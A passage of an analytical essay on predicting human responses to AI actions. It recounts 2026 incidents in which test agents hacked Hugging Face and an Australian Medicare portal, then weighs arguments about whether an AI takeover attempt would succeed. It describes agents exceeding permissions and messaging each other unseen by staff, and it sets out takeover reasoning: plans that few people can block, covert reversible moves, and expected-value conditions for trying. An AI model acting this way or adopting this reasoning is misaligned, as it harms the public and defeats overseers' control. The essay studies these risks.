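| Match with people in familiar settings | The prediction is worth investigating | Gives no guarantee for a new setting |
| Calibration with a human sample | An estimate with a known margin of error, for the setting sampled | No sample of behaviour exists before the first attempt |
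| Calibration with answers to a hypothetical question | What people say they would do | People may act differently |
| Preregistered predictions on new questions | The model is likely to do about as well on similar new questions | The action may be much less familiar than the questions |
| Backtests on past firsts, without leakage | The model has predicted some reactions to new actions | Few cases, which are not a random sample |
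| Bounds | The response lies within a stated range | Only as credible as the assumptions, and often wide |
| Disagreement between models | At least some of the predictions are wrong | Does not identify which ones |
| Agreement between models | The prediction does not depend on the choice of model | The models may share the same error |
| Small or staged trial | How people react at that scale, knowing what they know then | Misses rare and large-scale reactions, and warns people |
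| Match with everyday behaviour in the same place | Low-cost, reversible preparations are reasonable | Fear or new beliefs may change behaviour |
| Exploratory simulation | A particular reaction is possible and worth checking | Cannot rule out reactions it did not produce |

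## How have people reacted to AI systems acting without permission?

No AI system is known to have tried to seize control of a company or a country, so nobody has seen how people would respond. The nearest evidence comes from incidents in 2026, when AI agents broke into computer systems without permission, and from games in which people play officials facing an AI crisis.

### The attack on Hugging Face

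In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, which the company was testing on cybersecurity tasks, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had already missed several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was leaving messages for others and that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call saw no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the damage and let the tests resume, but the leaders in charge did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

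Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had detected the intrusion with the help of AI, closed the weaknesses, replaced the affected credentials and gone to the police. The company knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, about a week after the main break-in. OpenAI staff began stopping the tests that day, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July. According to software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

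Hugging Face's staff also tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. Predicting how defenders will respond therefore includes predicting what their AI tools will and won't do, which a forecaster could easily overlook.

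### A new rule for the same alert

After the attack, OpenAI began expecting its staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe monitoring alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The change could lead staff to make the opposite decision from the same evidence. Suppose an alert leaves them thinking there is a 10% chance of a serious problem, and half an hour of checking doesn't settle it. Staff who stop a test only when a serious problem seems more likely than not will let it continue, but under the new rule they will pause it. The night staff in the office alarm example changed their beliefs but kept their 20% threshold. At OpenAI the decision rule itself changed, which is what the Lucas critique warns about. A model that had learned from the staff's behaviour in June would probably make the wrong prediction for September.

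OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so this is only limited evidence that the system would catch a different kind of incident.

The account of the missed warnings also comes mostly from OpenAI. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July. That period excludes the June alert and the company's response after 19 July.

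### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, and people took much longer to notice. While researching medical spending, the agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took unpublished data. The government believes the agent did not reach any personal information.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November to reconstruct who knew what. The table divides the delay into stages.

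| Stage | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June – 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency responsible | 12 August – 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office hearing about it | 10–19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then emailed an address where the public can report security problems to the agency, Services Australia. Nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

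These delays had ordinary causes. There was too much activity for anyone to watch it all, the warning went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and a weekend fell in between. A model of how officials react to an AI attack could predict their fear or anger perfectly and still be wrong by weeks about when they would act.

OpenAI responded faster to a later case. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watched its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed it to warn the government of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). For the Medicare breach, the same step had taken 83 days. This comparison relies on Kwon's own account of one case, and it can't include cases that OpenAI hasn't detected.

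The attack on Hugging Face also led other companies to look for similar incidents. Infobae reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the attack, and that its head of safeguards told the committee the company had found no similar cases on Australian websites. In the weeks after the attack, however, both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing.

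Nobody knows how many incidents there have been. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The state said this was more than OpenAI had made public or outside researchers had found. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. If the figure is right, the well-known cases are a small and probably unrepresentative sample, and people may have done very little about many of the others.

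### Investigations, protests and refusals

Politicians responded to the attack on Hugging Face within weeks. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). A week later, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Alabama opened an investigation, and the states demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it had them under control (Business Standard, 2026, *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*).

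In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, began another investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and to pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies cared more about beating each other than about safety.

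At a Senate hearing on 30 September, senators were split over whether slowing AI down would hand the lead to China, according to Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear. The day before the hearing, President Donald Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His government did organise a non-binding agreement in which the main AI companies promised to develop the technology responsibly.

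Australia's government went further in response to a less damaging breach. In November it accepted all the recommendations of an official review and announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could fine companies. Companies would have to report promptly when a model acts against its developers' intentions, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* reports that the country's cybersecurity agency had already added the unintended actions of AI agents to its list of new threats.

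A forecaster could have predicted much of this from earlier corporate scandals, in which politicians also wrote letters, held hearings and sued. It would have been harder to predict whether anyone with the power to slow AI development would use it, because ordinary data breaches seldom raise that question. The difference between Australia and the United States shows how much that decision can depend on who is in office and what they think they would lose. Australia has no leading AI developer to hold back, whereas American politicians worry about falling behind China.

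In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, an agent pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept its code, and the maintainer rejected it. This single case is little evidence of how often maintainers would give in, but one maintainer's refusal can be enough to keep code out of a project.

### Two kinds of pause

OpenAI stopped the tests that had gone wrong, withdrew the model that had led the attack, and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company agreed in November to give four outside organisations deep access to its models and systems. By then OpenAI was under legal and political pressure, so it is hard to tell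 how much of this it would have done without that pressure.

Anthropic's behaviour in the same year is suggestive. In February 2026, Semafor reported, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, saying it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The summer's incidents followed, some of them involving Anthropic's own models. In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

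The pledge was a promise made in advance, and it would have applied to development as a whole even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic chose the summer pause after something had gone wrong, and that pause affected only some training and testing. The company had not reversed its February decision, and it could have paused in August without ever having made the pledge.

The case still shows how a forecast based on a stated policy could fail. Someone who read the February announcement might have predicted that Anthropic would keep training at full speed whatever happened, and would have been wrong a few months later. But the summer pauses do not show that AI companies would stop for long, or that they would stop if a competitor carried on.

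### Games about AI crises

Researchers can use games to study how people respond to events that have not occurred. RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series of crisis games called *Infinite Potential*, in which participants play the US president's senior national security advisers. In a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", they have to respond to destructive cyberattacks before they know who or what is behind them. The players' choices depended heavily on the answer. Advisers who blame a foreign state can threaten it or retaliate, but neither helps against an AI system that nobody controls.

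The attack on Hugging Face caused a milder form of the same uncertainty, because for five days after it was announced the public did not know that the agents belonged to OpenAI. Hugging Face could fix its weaknesses and replace its credentials without knowing this, but only OpenAI could shut the agents down. Not knowing who is responsible therefore hinders people less when they need to protect the target than when they need to stop the agents.

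In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play in teams through an invented crisis between the United States and China. They then asked language models to simulate similar teams, and compared the choices. The simulated teams showed considerable overall agreement with the human ones, but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. Their choices also depended on which model the researchers used and whether it first wrote out a discussion between the players.

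Those written discussions were unrealistic, because the simulated players hardly disagreed. Describing the players as having extreme traits, such as being pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the simulated decisions. The cooperation experiments had the same weakness, a narrow spread of behaviour. This could matter in a real crisis, since a single cautious person on call at OpenAI on 27 June might have stopped the test. Newer models may do better.

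The experts in this study were also responding to a human adversary, in a kind of crisis that diplomats and soldiers have prepared for over decades. Even a perfect match with their responses would be little evidence of how people would react to an attack by an AI system. Experts in a game are also only an approximation of officials in a crisis, because a player can order a hospital network offline without harming any patients, or threaten a war without having to fight it. This could make players bolder than real officials, or quicker to act, and we can't tell which from the games alone.

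The incidents have the opposite weakness, because the people involved had real jobs and reputations at stake but were not facing an attempt to seize control. When OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it concluded that they were "hyperfocused" on finding the answers to a test. Nobody had to decide whether to obey an AI system, or whether to shut down something that millions of people relied on. People who thought they were losing control of their country might react much more strongly than OpenAI's staff did in June, or they might be too divided or frightened to act together.

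Games also usually start after the stage that took longest in Australia. The players already know there is a crisis because they were invited to simulate one. If a game about the Medicare breach opened in the Prime Minister's office, it would begin on day 92.

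## Does the gap make an AI takeover attempt likely to fail?

An AI planning a takeover would have no more evidence than anyone else about how people would respond. Some AI risk sceptics argue that limits on prediction make a successful takeover unlikely. Their critics reply that a plan can work without accurate predictions of what people will do.

### The sceptical argument

The argument can be put in five steps:

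1. The success of a takeover attempt depends on how people respond, so the AI has to forecast their responses.
2. Nobody has ever responded to an AI takeover attempt, so the AI cannot check its forecasts against a record.
3. A realistic rehearsal would alert people.
4. The AI therefore cannot know that its plan will work.
5. It will therefore not try, or it will fail if it does.

This argument is a reconstruction. Three pairs of authors have argued that AI will be limited in predicting or influencing people, which supports the first and fourth steps. The reconstruction adds the premises about the missing record and the rehearsal, as well as the final step.

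Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even an AI with unlimited computing power could not predict everything people do. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. After about ten days, for example, a weather forecast is worse than a guess based on the historical climate. If the uncertainty starts at δ, doubles every τ days and makes the forecast useless when it reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

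τ × log₂(Δ/δ)

days. Suppose that the uncertainty doubles daily and the forecast fails when it has grown a thousandfold, which takes about ten days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would add only another ten days.

Heninger and Johnson say that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but that nobody knows how far this is true of the whole brain. They conclude only that unpredictable behaviour "might" make people harder to manipulate. Any obstacle from chaos would remain even if the AI had records of a thousand takeover attempts. It may matter less for crowds than for individuals, since the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. But Heninger and Johnson add that some chaotic systems can settle into different patterns depending on how they start, which makes even their statistics unpredictable.

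The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that an AI with long-term plans of its own would have a decisive advantage over people who have powerful AI tools for shorter tasks. They argue that extra intelligence improves a forecast less the further ahead the forecast is. Their evidence includes Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of large firms about 0.85, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about AI, because firms choose executives for many reasons and differences between people may be a poor guide to a system far outside the human range.

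Barak and Edelman also point out that a program learning chess can return to an earlier position and try another move, whereas nobody can reset the world. Long plans are especially hard to learn by trial and error. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of 100-step attempts will reach the reward. An AI could practise on simulated humans instead, but the value of the practice would depend on how accurate the simulation was. The essay is out of date in describing reinforcement learning as having had little success outside games, since developers now use it routinely to train general models, but the point about resetting the world still holds.

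In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the testable predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove, and that people are already close to the limit. They also argue that learning new things about societies often requires experiments on people, which societies will rightly restrict. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan calls existential threats a valid worry but expects many bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and their effects.

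### Plans that need little prediction

Several readers of Heninger and Johnson's post replied that an intelligent agent does not have to predict everything that matters to it. People cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, so they build houses that keep out both rain and snow. One reader suggested that a well-designed AI, asked to solve a problem, would produce plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

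The bus company could do the same by taking a £2 deposit from passengers when they board and then refusing to return it. It doesn't need to know whether they will argue, plead or leave quietly, because it has the money in every case. It needs only the coarse prediction that most people will pay the deposit, which ordinary experience supports.

But the company also has to keep the money. Over the following months, passengers may ask their banks to reverse the payment, the council may withdraw the company's licence, and a court may order refunds. By then everyone knows what the company did, so records of how people treated it before are a poor guide to how they will react. An AI that seized control would also have to keep it after people noticed. The sceptics' point therefore applies more strongly to keeping control than to taking it, unless people can no longer undo the takeover by the time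 they understand it.

Involving more parties can help or hurt a plan. Suppose that 20 organisations respond independently, and each has a 90% chance of doing what the AI expects. If any one of them can stop the plan by deviating, the chance of success is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If instead the AI needs help from only one of the 20, and each has just a 10% chance of giving it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Sceptics who say that errors compound are assuming the first kind of plan, and critics who say that the AI needs only one weak point are assuming the second. A plan to take control of a whole society probably has parts of both kinds.

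The organisations' responses may also be linked. If all 20 follow the same government's lead, the chance that they all behave as expected could be close to 90% instead of 12%, but a single misjudgement about that government would ruin the plan.

### Winning without foreseeing the moves

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to argue that one can be confident about an outcome without knowing how it will come about. A player much weaker than the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict what they will do and easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

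The Stockfish comparison is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed account of how an AI would win before taking the risk seriously, but it is less relevant to the AI's own uncertainty. Stockfish's opponents are confident that it will win because it has won a huge number of games under the same rules. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that the rules of chess are fully known, so everything that can happen in a game follows from them. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a society, where people can invent responses, change the law or bring in new allies halfway through.

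The outcome of a contest also depends on the resources each side starts with. Stockfish could not win with only a king, however well it played, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. The chess comparison supports a prediction about takeover only if the AI is much better than its opponents at the contest actually taking place and starts with enough resources to use its skill.

Barak and Edelman add that people would have AI tools of their own. Chess provides mixed evidence that this would help. They note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs could consistently beat programs playing alone. Programs have since improved so much that the human on such a team is probably unnecessary. People with AI tools could therefore lose their advantage, or come to depend on tools they do not fully control.

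A reader of their essay objected that even if elaborate long-term strategies usually give no advantage, an AI needs to find only one that does. This is true, but the AI also has to recognise that strategy, and when it searches through many plans it tends to pick ones it overrates, as in the Diplomacy experiment.

### Surprise and correction

People who have not noticed a change usually go on behaving as before, as the night staff did when they ignored their alarm. Their first responses to a takeover attempt might therefore have many precedents, which weakens the second step of the sceptical argument. But those precedents don't show the AI what people do once they realise what is happening.

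The AI could also adjust its plan as people respond. In their discussion of chaos, Heninger and Johnson use the example of pinball, and one reader replied that an expert player keeps the ball where the next shot is manageable. Suppose that random events push a plan off course by about one unit a day. With no correction, after 100 days it will typically be √100, or 10, units away from where it should be. An agent that removes half of the deviation every day will typically stay within about

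√(1 / (1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 1.2

units. It never has to predict more than a day ahead.

Other readers pointed out that this requires the agent to stay in contact with the people it is trying to influence, because the deviation starts growing again as soon as contact is lost. One suggested that if an AI needed continual adjustments to keep control of a person's mind, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to break its influence. The same reader noted that opponents who respond faster than the AI need much less intelligence to undo its adjustments than it needed to plan them, and that opponents who act at random are even harder to steer.

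An AI that misjudges how people will react cannot correct its plan if the mistake gets it shut down. Even when it can adjust, each adjustment may give people more evidence that something is wrong. Feedback is therefore most useful to an AI that can make small, reversible moves without attracting attention, and least useful for a single decisive step.

### How persuasive is AI?

An AI that can change people's minds has less need to predict what they would have done otherwise. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI persuasion in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again.

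The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
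| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

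In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6p. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion also depended more on how many factual claims a persuader made than on how many were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

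These results weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning but do not refute their prediction. Human persuaders were well short of the limit in this kind of persuasion, and the AI beat them through speed, which their essay had called irrelevant in most areas. But the prediction concerned persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and giving away £1 requires very little. The essay had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly.

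A person asked to help an AI seize control would be in a very different position from these participants, who had agreed to take part in a study, had little to lose and had no reason to suspect the person or machine they were talking to. Even so, more than half of those who began by opposing a proposal still did not support it after talking to an AI. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the charity experiment, its effect on a new donation was undetectable. This fading would matter less to a plan that required someone's agreement for ten minutes than to one that required their loyalty for a year. The study also did not test repeated conversations, which might sustain the effect.

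### How good is AI at forecasting?

AI forecasting has improved quickly since Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction in April 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored bots in each of four quarterly contests up to the middle of that year, although one of the differences may have been due to chance. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

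By July several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

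The claim of parity is disputed. The superforecasters in the comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate is becoming less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone, though they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. It matters here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction mentioned teams.

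Some of the AI systems' success may also come from copying. On many questions they are given the current prediction market price, which already sums up what other people think. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined 527 entrants and found none that clearly beat the price it had been given, after correcting for the number tested. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat it either. An unprecedented action planned in secret would have no market price to copy.

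Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction therefore looks weaker than it did in 2025, but parity on a disputed comparison and one tournament win do not show that AI meaningfully outperforms teams of trained people. It is also unclear how much better than those teams any forecaster could do. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares scores on Metaculus, where always answering 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25 and the professionals' error is about 0.12. Nobody knows how much of that remaining error is irreducible. According to the post, miraculous gains are unlikely, but further gains of ordinary size are possible.

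Even a large lead in these tournaments would not remove the main difficulty, which is that the most relevant historical frequency does not exist for an unprecedented action. AI's greatest advantage depends on such frequencies, according to a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company. He writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI can base almost every part of a forecast on detailed historical frequencies, and that it can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

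A planner also needs to predict what will happen if it acts, whereas most tournament questions are about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if X happens, how likely is Y?" than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Because researchers can't replay history, they are now replaying a computer strategy game to test whether AI can predict the effects of a single change.

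Astral Codex Ten also reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. They normally start from how often something has happened before and make small adjustments, which works badly when the future is unlike the past. Some experts think these errors are a single run of bad luck, because progress in different areas of AI is closely linked. If the method is at fault instead, an AI that wins forecasting tournaments could still be badly wrong about how people would react to a takeover attempt.

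### Uncertainty, deterrence and failure

The sceptical argument is a good reason to think an AI could not be certain of success, but that uncertainty would not necessarily deter the AI or make an attempt fail. For example, Russia's leaders invaded Ukraine without a reliable forecast, failed to take Kyiv and still caused a catastrophe.

Whether uncertainty deters an agent depends on what the agent believes and what it has to lose. Suppose that success is worth G to an AI, failure is worth L, and not trying is worth S. If it estimates the chance of success as p and wants the highest expected value, it will try when

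pG + (1 − p)L > S,

which means when p is greater than (S − L)/(G − L). The table compares three imaginary systems for which success is worth 100 and failure 0. In every case the true chance of success is 30%, but no record exists that would let a system check its estimate.

| System | Value of not trying | Chance of success needed | Its own estimate | Does it try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, with much to lose | 60 | 60% | 30% | No |
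| Cautious, with little to lose | 5 | 5% | 30% | Yes |
| Overconfident, with much to lose | 60 | 60% | 90% | Yes |

Only the first system is deterred. The second might expect its developers to delete it soon, which would make a 30% chance better than nothing. The third is mistaken, but finds out only after it has acted. Even the first might try later, once it had more evidence or resources, so uncertainty could delay an attempt without preventing it.

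Barak and Edelman describe deterrence as making the consequences of a bad action outweigh its benefits, and they doubt safety researchers' assumption that it would be impossible with powerful AI. In the example, people could deter the second system by making failure worse for it or by giving it more to lose by trying. Neither would deter the third unless it changed the calculation a great deal. The example also assumes that the AI weighs its options. OpenAI said the agents that attacked Hugging Face were narrowly focused on one task, and a system like that might never consider the consequences of being caught.

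When there are many AI systems, whether any of them attempts a takeover depends mostly on the most overconfident ones. Suppose 100 systems are like the first one in the table, except that their estimates of the chance of success vary around the true 30% in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About 2% of them will estimate the chance at more than 60% and try. If their errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the 100 will try. Copies of the same model would probably make similar errors, so either very few or a great many would try. An attempt can therefore still be likely even if a lack of evidence makes it more likely to fail.

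Missing evidence also does not make the true chance of success low. An AI could be equally unsure of its chance whether that chance was 5% or 95%. The chance depends on how people would actually respond, how much the plan relies on their response, and what resources each side has. The sceptics' evidence for a low chance is therefore strongest for plans that many people can block and that have to keep working for months after everyone has noticed, and much weaker for plans that few people can block or that do irreversible damage early.

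A failed takeover attempt could still do considerable harm. An overconfident AI could disrupt services that people depend on before anyone stopped it, and it might do more damage because it expected to succeed. An argument that takeover attempts usually fail would be reassuring about permanent loss of control, but much less reassuring about the harm the attempts cause.

### What defenders do not know

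The people who would have to respond to a takeover attempt also have little evidence to go on. A government doesn't know whether its officials would recognise an attempt in time, whether companies would obey an order to shut down their systems, or how long the public would put up with losing services it relied on. The government would also have to predict the AI, which might act quite differently from the systems tested beforehand. If both sides are guessing, the advantage goes to whichever can learn faster or recover more easily from a mistake.

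Unlike an AI planning a takeover, defenders can learn by rehearsing openly. An organisation that warns its staff about an exercise can still find out whether they know whom to call. But an AI could also learn from a public exercise how people intend to respond, and plan around it. Defenders can reduce this risk by keeping secret or randomising some details, such as which officials will be on duty.

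Both sides can also learn from real incidents. When a company publishes an account of how its staff missed an alert, other companies can correct the same weakness, and an AI trained on that account can learn how long the staff took to react.
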